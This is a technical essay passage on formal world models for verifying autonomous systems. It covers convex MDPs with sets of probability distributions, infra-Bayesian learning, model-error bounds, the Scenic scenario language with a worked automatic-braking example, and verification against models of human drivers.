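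A transition that is impossible under one distribution in the set must be impossible under all of them. The engineer therefore can't give a range from 0 to one in a million for the probability that a mattress falls off the lead car, though that would be the natural way to say she doesn't know whether it can happen. The difference between zero and a tiny probability matters for properties without a time limit. A car that drives forever never hits a mattress if the chance at each step is 0, but is certain to hit one eventually if the chance is any fixed positive number.

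The sets must also be independent of each other, a condition called rectangularity. Suppose that on dry roads lead cars brake hard in 3 per cent of encounters, and the automatic brake fails in 0.1 per cent of those. On wet roads people drive more carefully, so lead cars brake hard in only 1 per cent of encounters, but the automatic brake fails in 0.2 per cent of those. The risk over a hundred encounters is then about 0.3 per cent on dry roads and 0.2 per cent on wet ones. But a rectangular model keeps only the separate range for each quantity, so it allows the dry-road rate of hard braking to occur with the wet-road rate of brake failure. The verifier therefore reports a risk of 0.6 per cent, twice the real worst case. This error is safe because it overstates the risk, but in a model with dozens of linked quantities such errors can make a good system fail verification.

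If nature can choose $q$ afresh at each step, the data must also support a range for $q$ that holds in every encounter, given everything that has happened so far, and not just on average over all cars. If most failures come from dirty lenses, $q$ may average 0.0015 across the fleet but be close to 1 for a car with a dirty lens. If lead cars brake hard in 2 per cent of encounters, that car's chance of a collision in the next hundred encounters is about 87 per cent.

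### What convex MDPs have done in practice

Puggelli and colleagues tested their tool on a standard collection of verification problems and reported two in detail, both about computer networks. In the first, several processes flip coins to agree on a value. With fair coins, raising a certain setting of the protocol raises the guaranteed chance that they all agree on it. But if one process has a coin that may be biased by just 1 per cent, raising the setting soon lowers that chance, so a designer who trusted the model with exactly fair coins would have changed the setting in the wrong direction. With a possible bias of 15 per cent, the chance quickly falls to 0 as the setting is raised.

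In the second problem, devices pick their own addresses on a home network. Uncertainty about how often messages get lost raised the worst-case chance of missing the deadline by as much as tenfold. Adding uncertainty about the choice of address raised it by as much as fifteenfold.

The largest model the tool finished had about 2 million states and transitions and took 45 minutes. One with 14 million exceeded the one-hour limit. That capacity is enough for many protocols, but a road model with ten variables, each taking ten values, has 10 billion states. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model, but that size grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs* (Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál, 2014) shrinks the model by merging states that behave alike. It reports a substantial reduction in one case study, though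 merging takes time exponential in the number of uncertain branches a state has.

Designing a system is harder than checking one. The calculation above maximizes risk over both actions and distributions, whereas a designer looks for actions that minimize risk under the worst distribution. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies this problem for discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive. Finding the worst case for a fixed policy that depends only on the current state takes polynomial time. Deciding whether any good enough policy exists is at least as hard as solving parity games, a class of two-player games with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Both results assume rectangular sets. If the discount rate is fixed in advance, finding the best policy also takes polynomial time. Guaranteed-safe AI mostly faces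 the easier problem of checking, since its verifier judges a policy that somebody else has produced. But its definition allows policies that depend on the whole history, which Pérez's result for a fixed policy does not cover.

### Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty together

A person can express Bayesian uncertainty as a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. The engineer's uncertainty about ordinary hard braking is Bayesian. Her uncertainty about whether somebody will stage an accident may be Knightian, meaning that she has no basis for assigning a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to handle both kinds, and describe doing so satisfactorily as a key challenge.

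The formal world model in guaranteed-safe AI closely resembles a convex MDP, because it assigns a set of distributions to each state and action. It drops the limits on the number of states and the shape of the sets, and it allows for a system that sees only part of the state. Since each state and action has its own set, the problem with wet and dry roads arises here too. The modeller can fix it by making the weather part of the state, and can treat an unknown constant such as $p$ in the same way. But $p$ can take infinitely many values, so the model then has infinitely many states and the 2013 theorem no longer applies.

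The definition also leaves open how to evaluate a world model that contains a set of distributions. The specification gives one number for each policy and world model, so someone has to decide whether that number is the worst case, an average or something else. In the braking example, the number could be 0.3 or 0.6 per cent, depending on that decision.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite a range of existing work without choosing a formalism, from the theory of communicating computer processes in the 1980s to robot motion planning in the 1990s and recent mathematics. Halpern, a contributing author, had worked with Leung on a way to attach a weight to each probability distribution in a set. Evidence lowers the weight of distributions that explain it badly, whereas a likelihood region would exclude them.

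Another work on their list is by Kosoy, who with Appel began publishing a theory called infra-Bayesianism in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which predicts everything, and its usual guarantees assume that one of them is true. That assumption fails in the real world because a computer cannot hold a complete description of the world it is part of. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial, so it can be exactly true while leaving out most of the world. For example, it might specify that the brake fails at most twice in a thousand hard stops without specifying what other drivers do. The learner assigns ordinary Bayesian probabilities to several partial hypotheses and handles Knightian uncertainty by assuming the worst about whatever each one leaves open.

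A person who chooses the plan with the best worst case may prefer a different plan after receiving news she had already allowed for, because the news can change which case is worst. Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents this by also keeping track of how well the plan would have done if the news had been different.

Levi gave the name "credal set" to a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents a belief, and Walley built a general theory of probability on such sets. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out that choosing the action with the best worst-case expected value follows from natural axioms about preferences. It studies a learner that repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and has to discover the credal set as it goes. The paper compares the learner's results with what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true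 set from the start. This standard is easier to meet than the best choice in hindsight, and it is a fair one for safety because a guarantee concerns the worst case.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which ARIA helped to fund, proves limits on how far such a learner falls short. In one of its examples, a hypothesis contains only a recommended action for each state and a lower limit on an average that combines the immediate reward with a score for the next state. It predicts nothing about other actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims a practical advantage for agents built on the theory. The verifier that Puggelli and colleagues built does not learn, so somebody has to choose the sets of distributions beforehand. But other researchers have studied learning in robust MDPs, which include convex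 MDPs, so learning with sets of distributions is not new in itself.

### Joining models together

A model of a road is usually built in parts. One team models the drivers, another models the camera, and someone combines the results. This is routine when the models use only probabilities, but it can go wrong when they use sets of distributions. For example, if the driver model and the camera model separately leave open whether the weather is wet or dry, the combined model allows dry weather for the drivers and wet weather for the camera at the same time.

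*Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) addresses this by naming each nondeterministic choice. If both models refer to the same choice called "weather", that choice is made only once in the joined model. This gives tighter bounds than plain convex sets do. In the example, the risk would again be 0.3 per cent. The paper supplies the mathematics a programming language would need, but building a verifier that can use it on a large model is separate work.

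ARIA wants to go much further. Ammann's 2026 thesis proposes developing a common foundation on which people could define specialised modelling languages, such as differential equations, Markov processes and circuit diagrams, and combine models written in them. The foundation would support both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. It would also drop the assumption that a model has finitely many states, or even finitely many dimensions, and require only that the state space be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover it (in ordinary space, a compact piece is one that is closed and bounded). An endless road is σ-compact, because stretches of 1 km, 2 km, 3 km and so on together cover it.

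The thesis proposes using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together, because many modelling languages can be drawn as diagrams of connected parts. It compares this approach to Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis of SQL databases. ARIA plans to deliver a precise definition of the languages, operations for combining models, a storage format that supports version control, and a library of results showing which combinations are valid.

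These are aims, and a convex MDP can already meet them in part. It can give a well-measured probability for one transition and a wide range for another, and existing software can find the worst case. The newer proposals add infinite state spaces and reliable ways to combine models, and they extend the theory of learning. A realistic version of the braking problem would need all three. So far, the support for these proposals is mostly theorems about learners and programming languages. A more expressive language can also make verification harder. If a language can describe any computer program, no algorithm can answer every question about its models, so ARIA will have to find parts of its language in which verifiers still work, as Puggelli and colleagues did for PCTL.

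### How wrong can the model be?

For errors that the sets don't cover, Dalrymple and colleagues offer only the bound $(1-\epsilon)^n$, for a model that may be wrong with probability up to $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. The bound falls roughly as $e^{-\epsilon n}$, so it becomes weak as $n$ approaches $1/\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.0001, it is 90 per cent after 1,000 steps and 37 per cent after 10,000.

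One proposal is to deploy a system for a limited time and verify it again before it continues. A run of 1,000 steps then has about a 90 per cent chance of being free of errors, but the chance that ten consecutive runs are all free of errors is only about 37 per cent, unless somebody finds and corrects errors between runs.

The bound is pessimistic because it counts every error as a failure, although most errors about a road are harmless. It can also be too optimistic. Multiplying the factors is valid if the chance of an error stays below $\epsilon$ at each step, whatever has happened before, but a low average error rate doesn't ensure this. If exactly one mattress falls at a random moment on every trip of 10,000 steps, the chance at each step is 0.0001, but the model is wrong on every trip and the guarantee is worthless. If the model is instead wrong for the whole of one trip in 10,000 and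 right on all the others, the chance at each step is again 0.0001, but the guarantee holds on 99.99 per cent of trips. The average error rate alone is therefore very weak evidence of whether the guarantee will hold on a given trip.

A model that only lists possibilities is wrong if something happens that isn't on the list, while a model with probabilities is wrong if the true probabilities lie outside its sets, which no single event can show. The engineer can reduce the risk of error by widening the sets, but this weakens the result. If she leaves hard braking nondeterministic, her model can't be wrong about how often lead cars brake hard, but her bound is 18 per cent. With the narrow ranges, it is 0.6 per cent. If those ranges have an error rate of 0.0001 per encounter, model error adds about 1 per cent over the hundred encounters, which is more than all the risk the model describes.

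One way to estimate $\epsilon$ is by testing. About 30,000 independent steps without an error would support a value of 0.0001 with 95 per cent confidence. But successive moments on a road are far from independent, and an error in a variable that nobody measures may go unseen. The estimate also assumes that future conditions will resemble the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues tell developers to expect conditions to shift, because powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. They use this to argue against relying on tests for safety, and the argument applies equally to tests of the world model.

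The remaining option is expert judgement, which their phrase "we have reason to believe" allows. By their own standards, an expert who can't justify a single value should give a range. Suppose she is sure only that $\epsilon$ lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. Over 10,000 steps, the guarantee is then between 99 per cent and 0.005 per cent, and a regulator who wants the worst case has to use the lower figure.

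## Writing the environment as a scenario program

A road model with 10 billion states is too large to write out as a table or check by reading. A program of a few lines can define a model that large by giving rules for generating the states. Researchers at Berkeley, including Seshia and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, designed Scenic, a language for writing such programs. The 2019 version (Fremont, Yue and colleagues) describes the world at a single moment, and the 2020 version (Fremont, Kim and colleagues) adds behaviour over time.

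Scenic is a probabilistic programming language, so its programs can make random choices as they run. Each run produces one scene, which gives every object a position, a direction and other properties. The scene can vary from run to run, and the program defines a probability distribution over the possible scenes. A simulator then turns each scene into camera images or moving traffic.

### Placing objects and rejecting scenes

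If a programmer places a dozen cars on a map at random, many face the wrong way and some overlap. The first of Scenic's two remedies is a vocabulary of geometric relations. A program can place a car to the left of a point on the kerb, ahead of another car, or a certain distance along a curving road, and Scenic computes the coordinates. To put the side of a car half a metre from the kerb, Scenic needs the car's width, which depends on the model of car, so it picks the model first.

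Any property the programmer leaves out takes a default value. A car with no stated position stands at a random point on the road, facing the way traffic flows. These defaults keep programs short. Fremont and colleagues describe a badly parked car, turned 10 to 20 degrees from the direction of the road, in four lines, and three lanes of bumper-to-bumper traffic in about twenty.

The second remedy is a constraint, which the programmer states with the word `require`. Scenic generates a scene, checks it, and throws it away and starts again if it breaks any constraint. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. If $p(s)$ is the probability of scene $s$ before the check, and $C$ is the set of scenes that satisfy every constraint, then the accepted scenes follow the distribution

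$$p(s \mid C) = \frac{p(s)}{P(C)} \quad \text{for } s \in C,$$

and all other scenes have probability zero. Three constraints apply by default. Objects must not overlap, they must lie inside the permitted area, and they must be visible from the `ego`, the object whose viewpoint the scene takes.

Rejection sampling can be slow, and if no scene satisfies the constraints it never finishes. Scenic reduces the number of rejected samples by ruling out some positions in advance. The centre of a car must be at least half the car's width from the edge of the road, so Scenic can trim a strip from each side of the road without losing a valid scene. If a car has to reach a junction within 10 seconds and never exceeds 20 metres per second, it must start within 200 metres of the junction. This pruning sometimes cut the number of samples by a factor of three or more. Every reasonable scenario that Fremont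 and colleagues tried needed at most a few hundred attempts per scene, which took a few seconds.

### Behaviour over time

The 2020 version of Scenic lets a programmer give an object a behaviour, a function that runs alongside the simulation and chooses the object's actions at each time step. Behaviours can react to what happens. For example, a parked car can wait until the `ego` is within 15 metres and then pull out. A moving car can follow its lane, brake fully whenever anything comes within 5 metres, and then resume. A programmer can also require a condition to hold at every step, or at least one step, and Scenic discards any simulation that violates it.

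Such a program outputs a starting scene and a policy that maps the history so far to the agents' next actions. Scenic sends those actions to a simulator, which calculates their effects using its own physics and returns the new positions.

### The automatic brake in eleven lines

In a tutorial, Seshia, Torfah and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, showed a scenario in which a lead car keeps stopping and starting and the car behind has to brake. A simpler program for the braking example might look like this, again with invented figures:

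```
1   model scenic.domains.driving.model
2   v = Range(10, 30)
3   gap = Range(10, 40)
4   require gap >= 1.0 * v
5   behavior StopSuddenly(v):
6       do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=v) for Range(1, 5) seconds
7       while True:
8           take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(1)
9   ego = Car with speed v, with behavior AutomaticBrake(v)
10  Car ahead of ego by gap, with speed v, with behavior StopSuddenly(v)
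11  terminate when ego.speed < 0.1
```

Line 1 loads a library of roads, lanes, cars and ordinary driving behaviours that works with several simulators. Line 2 picks a speed for both cars, between 10 and 30 metres per second, and line 3 picks a gap between 10 and 40 metres. Every value in each range is equally likely. Line 4 requires the gap to be at least the distance the following car travels in one second.

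Lines 5 to 8 describe the lead driver, who follows the lane for one to five seconds and then brakes as hard as possible until the run ends. Line 9 puts the car with the automatic brake at a random point on the road. `AutomaticBrake` stands for the system under test, which the engineer defines in another file. Line 10 places the lead car, with the gap measured from bumper to bumper, and line 11 ends the run when the following car stops.

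Suppose the road is long and straight, both cars brake at 8 metres per second squared under full braking, and the automatic brake reacts after half a second. The gap then shrinks by the distance travelled in that half second, $0.5v$, so it falls below 2 metres whenever it starts out smaller than $2 + 0.5v$. With this condition, we can work out by hand what the program would produce with and without line 4.

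| | Without line 4 | With line 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 20 m/s | 18.3 m/s |
| Scenes with a speed above 20 m/s | 50% | 37.5% |
| Average gap | 25 m | 29.2 m |
| Runs in which the gap falls below 2 m | about 8% | 0% |

Line 4 makes slow traffic more common, which its author may not have intended. At 10 metres per second every gap in the range satisfies the constraint, but at 30 metres per second only a third of them do, so Scenic rejects more of the fast scenes. The line also removes every failure, so the brake looks flawless even though it fails on about one run in twelve without the constraint.

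The program assumes that drivers always leave a one-second gap, which is doubtful on a busy motorway. Line 4 states this assumption explicitly, so a critic can find it.

A programmer can soften a constraint. If a survey found that 90 per cent of drivers leave a second's gap, the programmer might write `require[0.9]`, which under the paper's definition enforces the constraint on a random 90 per cent of attempts. But two-thirds of the generated scenes satisfy the constraint anyway, and about 90 per cent of the rest are rejected, so about 95 per cent of the accepted scenes satisfy it. The brake then fails on about 1.2 per cent of runs, compared with about 2.5 per cent if exactly 90 per cent of scenes satisfied the constraint. Fremont and colleagues promise only that the condition holds at least as often as the stated number. This is useful for making sure that training data include enough of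 something, but it makes the number a poor way to enter a survey result.

A worse mistake would be to use `require` for the safety specification, that the gap stay above 2 metres at every step. Scenic would then discard every simulation in which the brake failed, and the brake would seem perfect. Constraints in a scenario program are assumptions about the environment, so the specification has to go in the tool that evaluates the runs.

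The library adds other assumptions. In the library that Fremont and colleagues wrote for their main experiments, a car can see only 30 metres. With that setting, the default visibility rule would remove the longest gaps from the braking example, though no line in the program would show it. Line 8 also doesn't specify how hard the lead car brakes. The car applies its brakes fully, and the simulator determines the resulting deceleration. The earlier environment model stated a limit of 8 metres per second squared, but here a reader would have to look for the limit in the simulator's settings.

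### Experiments with generated scenes

Fremont and colleagues tested Scenic mainly on SqueezeDet, a neural network that finds cars in images. They rendered scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and measured precision, the share of the network's detections that are correct, and recall, the share of actual cars it detects.

First they trained the network on 4,000 images from very general programs, with one to four cars in view. On new images from the same programs, precision was 83.1 per cent. It rose to 85.7 per cent in sunshine at noon and fell to 72.8 per cent in rain at midnight. Recall stayed between 92 and 95 per cent throughout, so the extra errors in bad conditions were mostly detections of cars that weren't there. Rain was less common than dry weather in the training programs, which may explain part of the difference.

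The main experiment dealt with scenes in which one car partly hides another. The researchers trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 images from an existing set of screenshots, taken at regular intervals while the game's own drivers wandered around. Other researchers had shown that networks trained on this set did well on real photographs. Fremont and colleagues then wrote a short program that places one car behind another, shifted sideways so that part of it still shows, and used it to generate 250 images. These replaced 250 randomly chosen screenshots, or 5 per cent of the training set. The reported results are averages over eight training runs.

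| Training images | Precision, screenshots | Recall, screenshots | Precision, hidden cars | Recall, hidden cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 screenshots | 72.9% | 37.1% | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| 4,750 screenshots and 250 generated | 73.1% | 37.0% | 68.9% | 67.3% |

Precision on hidden cars rose by about 6 points, and the network did as well as before on ordinary screenshots. This comparison alone is not conclusive, because the runs varied by about 6 points either way before the swap and 3 after it. Average precision, a combined measure, gives a clearer result. It rose from 61.7 to 65.8 per cent, with a spread of about 2 points or less. All the test images came from the game, though, and those of hidden cars came from the same program as the 250 new training images, so the network was tested on exactly the kind of scene it had trained on. The experiment did not test whether the network would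 also do better on photographs of real streets.

Another experiment began with an image of one car in which the network had detected three. The researchers wrote the scene as a program and varied one aspect at a time. Precision was 80.3 per cent when they varied the car's model and colour, but only 50.5 per cent when they changed the background, so the background had little to do with the error. Further variations suggested that the network had trouble with cars close to the camera. Replacing a tenth of the training images with images of close-up cars raised precision on general scenes from 82.9 to 87.4 per cent, while recall fell by about a point. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original image instead lowered precision to 78.7 per cent. This is better evidence than the hidden-car experiment because the test images came from the general programs rather than the one that produced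 the new training data.

The researchers also tried a scenario that unfolds over time in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car turns right on a green light while another car runs the red, and the two must stay more than 5 metres apart. The researchers used VerifAI, a companion tool that searches for failures, to run 2,000 simulations in each of two virtual towns. The cars broke the distance rule in about 21 per cent of simulations in one town and 17 per cent in the other. Failures were most common at junctions with four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 metres, where both cars tended to merge into the same lane at once.

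### Frequencies that somebody chose

In that program, another car runs a red light every time, because the program was written to study that situation. The 21 per cent figure describes how the car copes with the situation. It does not measure how often the situation occurs, so it is not the overall risk of a near miss when turning right.

The same goes for less obvious choices. In the library for the video game, the default colours of cars follow real sales statistics, while the 13 available car models are all equally likely. The generated images look equally plausible whether a distribution came from data or was chosen for convenience.

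Departing from real frequencies often helps in training and testing. The 250 images of hidden cars were useful because they made such images more common in the training set than they would have been by chance. But Fremont and colleagues also propose using a program to specify the distribution of environments in which a system should work correctly with high probability. Such a program has to get the frequencies at least roughly right. Since the syntax is the same for both purposes, whoever writes the program has to state which one it serves, and regulators should ask about this.

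An engineer can sometimes correct the frequencies afterwards. In the braking program without line 4, about a quarter of the runs that start with less than a second's gap end in failure. If a survey found that 3 per cent of real following happens at such gaps, she could multiply the two to estimate a failure rate of about 0.7 per cent. But the estimate is right only if the program also has the right mixture of speeds and gaps among tailgaters, and that mixture is determined only by the two ranges someone typed into the program.

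The simulator sets limits that better statistics can't remove. Grand Theft Auto V has 14 kinds of weather and fixed car shapes, so Scenic could change a car's colour but not its shape, for example by adding a sofa tied to the roof. The game's map wasn't available either, so the researchers reconstructed the roads from a bird's-eye picture. Some images showed cars on pavements, and the researchers had to remove them by hand.

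### OpenSCENARIO DSL and RoadLogic

OpenSCENARIO DSL, a car-industry language published by the standards organisation ASAM, describes traffic situations without probabilities. An engineer states what must be true of the traffic and leaves open how it comes about. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes overtaking this way, without specifying steering angles: one car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane, moves to the lane on its left, gets ahead, and ends up back in the original lane 5 to 10 metres in front.

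In the formalised part of the language, any recorded run either satisfies such a description or doesn't. Conditions apply at the beginning or end of each stage, and stages can run in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. A scenario is therefore a set of permitted behaviours, like the nondeterministic environment model in the first braking example, and its author doesn't have to justify any assumptions about how often each behaviour occurs.

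The drawback is that someone has to find runs that fit the description before simulating them. RoadLogic does this automatically, and Bartocci and colleagues present it as the first open-source tool to do so. It translates the description into an automaton, a diagram of stages with conditions for moving between them. A logic solver finds a sequence of manoeuvres that satisfies the conditions, and a motion planner turns this into paths that real cars could drive. A monitor then checks each simulated run against the automaton, and the tool keeps only the runs that pass. Bartocci and colleagues report that RoadLogic consistently produced realistic runs matching the description within minutes.

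A verifier needs a set of permitted behaviours, but RoadLogic produces examples from the set and doesn't show that a car is safe in all of them. RoadLogic would also suit the braking example badly, because it assumes that every vehicle starts from a standstill and its definition of driving requires a car to move forward at every step. The two cars therefore couldn't begin at 20 metres per second or wait after stopping.

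Bartocci and colleagues call Scenic an operational language, meaning that its programs spell out how a scenario runs. Lines 5 to 8 above do this, but line 4 simply states what must hold, so the two languages differ less than you would expect from the label.

### ScenicRules

A scenario program doesn't define good driving. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) combines Scenic programs with 19 driving objectives, from avoiding pedestrians to keeping passengers comfortable. It sorts the objectives into ranked groups, and the ranking can change with the situation. An ambulance on duty may put progress above staying on the correct side of the road, while a car with worn brakes should give more weight to keeping its distance. An engineer therefore can't always settle the specification $\Phi$ before describing the environment $E$.

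To check whether the ranking was sensible, the researchers compared it with people's judgements about which of two ways of driving through a scene was better. The ranking matched the majority preference about 81 per cent of the time. The median person in the dataset agreed with the majority about 84 per cent of the time, so the ranking had little room to do better.

The benchmark has 200 programs for common situations and 27 for near-accidents. A language model drafted the near-accident programs from Californian reports of collisions involving autonomous vehicles. For the common situations, the researchers wrote a generator that combines manoeuvres and positions. With up to three other road users, it can produce over a million combinations, so they restricted it to two smaller families and chose 100 programs from each. The larger family has 3,232 combinations, each described by seven attributes,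 and every combination they left out differs from a chosen one in at most two of those attributes.

This method covers a list efficiently. The researchers report that the chosen programs include all the manoeuvres and relative positions in the two families, but the list contains only cars and pedestrians, with a few actions for each. It doesn't include events such as an object falling off a roof. The collision reports help because real accidents include things that a person writing a generator might not think of.

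Chang and colleagues tested two driving systems, a rule-based planner and a policy that learned by trial and error. In common scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the planner broke at least one rule in 77 per cent of runs and the learned policy in 97 per cent. These rates are high partly because a slight departure from the centre of a lane can count as a violation, and because a search algorithm was choosing parameters to provoke failures. The variety of failures is more informative than these rates. In one program, a car drives straight through a junction while an oncoming car turns left across its path. The system under test crashed into the other car in one run and avoided the crash in another by swerving off the road.

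### From traffic scenes to world models

Dalrymple and colleagues cite Scenic as a promising formalism for world models. It suits their aim of a model that people can inspect, because an engineer can read an eleven-line program and object to a specific line.

The 2024 definition goes beyond Scenic by allowing a set of distributions. An ordinary Scenic program defines only one, so if its author guessed a range, every later result depends on that guess. Scenic's external parameters come close to allowing a set, since they can have a range of possible values with no fixed probabilities. In practice, a search tool such as VerifAI picks the values, and a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that there are none.

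A Scenic program is also only part of a world model in their sense, which has to cover the results of actions. Scenic supplies the starting state and the choices of the other agents, but the simulator determines what those choices lead to. Fremont and colleagues note that, from the program's side, this is an unknown, black-box function. They say it may be possible to prove properties of a system combined with its scenario program. For a moving car, such a proof would also need a mathematical model of the physics. Someone auditing the program's eleven lines would not see any assumptions about tyres or wet roads.

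Fremont and colleagues have also used Scenic outside driving. They generated rubble fields for a Mars rover and, with Boeing, applied the language to an aircraft navigation system. But in every case the environment consists of physical objects at particular places, and Scenic's basic types include points, directions and regions of a flat map. It has no comparable vocabulary for prices, diseases or habits. Suppose owners of automatic brakes gradually become less attentive to the road. A programmer could define a parameter called `attention`, but Scenic would only pass the number to the simulator, and somebody would have to build a simulator of how attention changes over the years.

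Scenic also draws each scene afresh, so what the system did in one run has no effect on the next. If other drivers start taking advantage of cars with automatic brakes, the program's frequencies become out of date. The program's author could model that change within a single very long run, but ten years of driving for 300 hours a year, in steps of a tenth of a second, would take 108 million steps per sample. Rejection sampling would add to the computation because it discards runs that break a constraint. If each simulated hour had an independent 1% chance of breaking a constraint that had to hold throughout, only about one run in 23,000 would get through the first thousand hours.

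## Modelling the people in the environment

A scenario program can make the lead driver do almost anything, so its author still has to decide what to assume about real drivers. The proof for the automatic brake depends on assuming that the lead car never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared and never moves backwards.

### How many behaviours to allow

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* and its 2022 version warn that nondeterministic models of traffic raise too many false alarms to be useful. Yet in 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues, including Seshia, recommended using nondeterminism to model people, to keep the model readable.

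The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because the 2022 paper objects only to *purely* nondeterministic models, and a footnote in the 2024 paper describes something more flexible. The world model gives each person a set of possible behaviours, each of which may involve chance, and the verifier has to check the specification for every one. For example, an engineer could describe three kinds of lead driver, who brake hard in 1, 2 and 3 per cent of encounters, and require a proof that covers all three. This model would be consistent with both papers. With five such drivers around the car, the proof would have to cover only 243 combinations.

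However, a narrower set may no longer be an over-approximation. A driver who brakes hard in 10 per cent of encounters is not on the list of three, so the proof does not cover her. The footnote leaves open how to choose the set, which is most of the difficulty.

### Drivers in a simulator

The obvious reason to leave a behaviour out of a model is that people don't do it. In 2014, Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues fitted models to individual drivers in a car simulator (*Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*). Their subjects drove four courses while a Kinect, a camera that tracks body position, followed their wrists, elbows and shoulders. A phone app distracted them with prompts to take calls or send texts. The researchers collected over an hour of training data and sampled the steering angle every 30 milliseconds.

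An algorithm sorted the data into 50 kinds of road situation, based on the next four seconds of road, and divided each into three kinds of driver posture. For each of the 150 combinations, the model predicts the next 1.2 seconds from what the same driver did earlier in similar conditions. If a fifth of the driver's earlier trajectories drifted off the road, the model assigns drifting off a probability of about 20 per cent. The researchers chained these predictions together along a road with a right and a left bend, let each probability vary within a set around its estimate, as in a convex MDP, and ran the verifier that Puggelli's group had built.

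The researchers reported results for three drivers. All three were more likely to leave the road when distracted, though the size of the difference varied. An obstacle before the first bend raised the risk for all three. The model also captured individual habits. One driver often ended up in the left lane, and another rarely braked. When the researchers left out the uncertainty and used single probabilities, the estimated risk was significantly lower, which they considered too optimistic.

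Their sets may still be too narrow. When the sets are intervals, a "confidence level" of 95 per cent means that each measured probability can vary by 5 per cent of its own value. A measurement of 0.2 becomes a range from 0.19 to 0.21, even if it is based on two trajectories out of ten, for which a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.56. Their other kind of set, the likelihood region, takes the amount of data into account. But under the paper's formula, it shrinks as the confidence level rises, whereas a standard confidence region would grow.

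The study also covers less than someone verifying the automatic brake would need. It labels drivers attentive if they seem to have both hands on the wheel, so a daydreamer can count as attentive. It verifies only human driving, and Sadigh and colleagues left combining this with an automatic system for later. Data from three drivers on one stretch of road also can't establish what other drivers never do.

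More data helps, but some methods discard the cases that matter most for safety. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) uses 1,000 lane changes by ten people to find the most precise set of states a human-driven car is likely to enter, and rejects outliers up to a chosen probability. This makes sense for predicting what a driver will probably do next, but a verifier needs the outliers, which may include a driver who swerves violently. *Hierarchical Learned Risk-Aware Planning Framework for Human Driving Modeling* (2024) reports a related weakness. Its predictions get slightly worse as drivers get more aggressive, and it can't reproduce manoeuvres missing from its training data.

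A psychological theory could fill some of these gaps. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019) takes a driver model built in ACT-R, a general theory of human cognition, and converts it into a Markov chain. The number of states grows exponentially with the resolution, so the paper cuts the variables from seven to five to keep verification possible. The proof therefore depends on the theory being right and on the two dropped variables making no difference.

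### Inferring what drivers want

Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that drivers pursue goals and infers those goals from their driving. A model of a driver's goals can predict behaviour in situations that nobody recorded, as long as the inferred goals are correct.

*Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars* (Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, 2019) scores each moment of driving by a weighted sum of five features: distance from the edge of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, heading, speed and distance from other cars. The learning algorithm finds the weights that best explain the recorded driving, assuming that people choose higher-scoring trajectories more often. The features were chosen by hand, and they leave out other goals a driver may have, such as reaching an exit or staging an accident for the insurance money.

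The three authors deal with this by allowing the learned score to be wrong. Suppose that it differs from the driver's true score by less than $\delta$ for every trajectory. They prove that the driver may then choose any trajectory whose learned score $R$ satisfies

$$R > R^* - 2\delta,$$

where $R^*$ is the highest learned score available. If $R^*$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the driver may choose anything that scores above 0.8, because the true score of that trajectory could be 0.1 higher and that of the apparent best 0.1 lower. This is nondeterminism around a learned prediction, and $\delta$ controls how much of it there is.

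They then searched for the permitted human behaviour that was worst for an autonomous car. They found a collision once $\delta$ reached 0.11 in a lane change and 0.025 at an intersection. To find realistic values of $\delta$, they asked for 100 comparisons between pairs of trajectories and measured how often the learned scores disagreed with the answers. They settled on $\delta = 0.1$ at a stated confidence level of 0.74. With that value, the lane change narrowly passes and the intersection fails.

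A confidence level of 0.74 is low for a safety claim, and the lane change would fail if $\delta$ were only a tenth larger. The search can also get stuck before it finds the worst behaviour, and the authors suspect this happened at the intersection. They acknowledge that people may not drive the way they prefer in a comparison.

In principle, $\delta$ covers goals that the five features leave out, but the estimate of $\delta$ can reflect such a goal only if the comparisons involve it. For example, if no pair of trajectories includes a motorway exit, the answers contain no information about how strongly a driver wants to reach one.

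### Bounds learned from counterexamples

If a verifier has reliable limits on what drivers do, it can work without a model of what they want. *Counter-Example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior* (Chen, Dathathri and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to learn such limits only where the proof needs them.

The method starts with a model in which other drivers can do anything physically possible, and uses a search tool to look for failures. These failures may involve actions people don't take, so a classifier then draws a boundary that permits every recorded human action and excludes as many of the actions from the failures as it can. The search runs again inside the new boundary, and the cycle repeats until the search finds no more failures. The boundary depends on the situation, so it can allow a driver to accelerate hard on an empty road but not when another car is directly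 in front.

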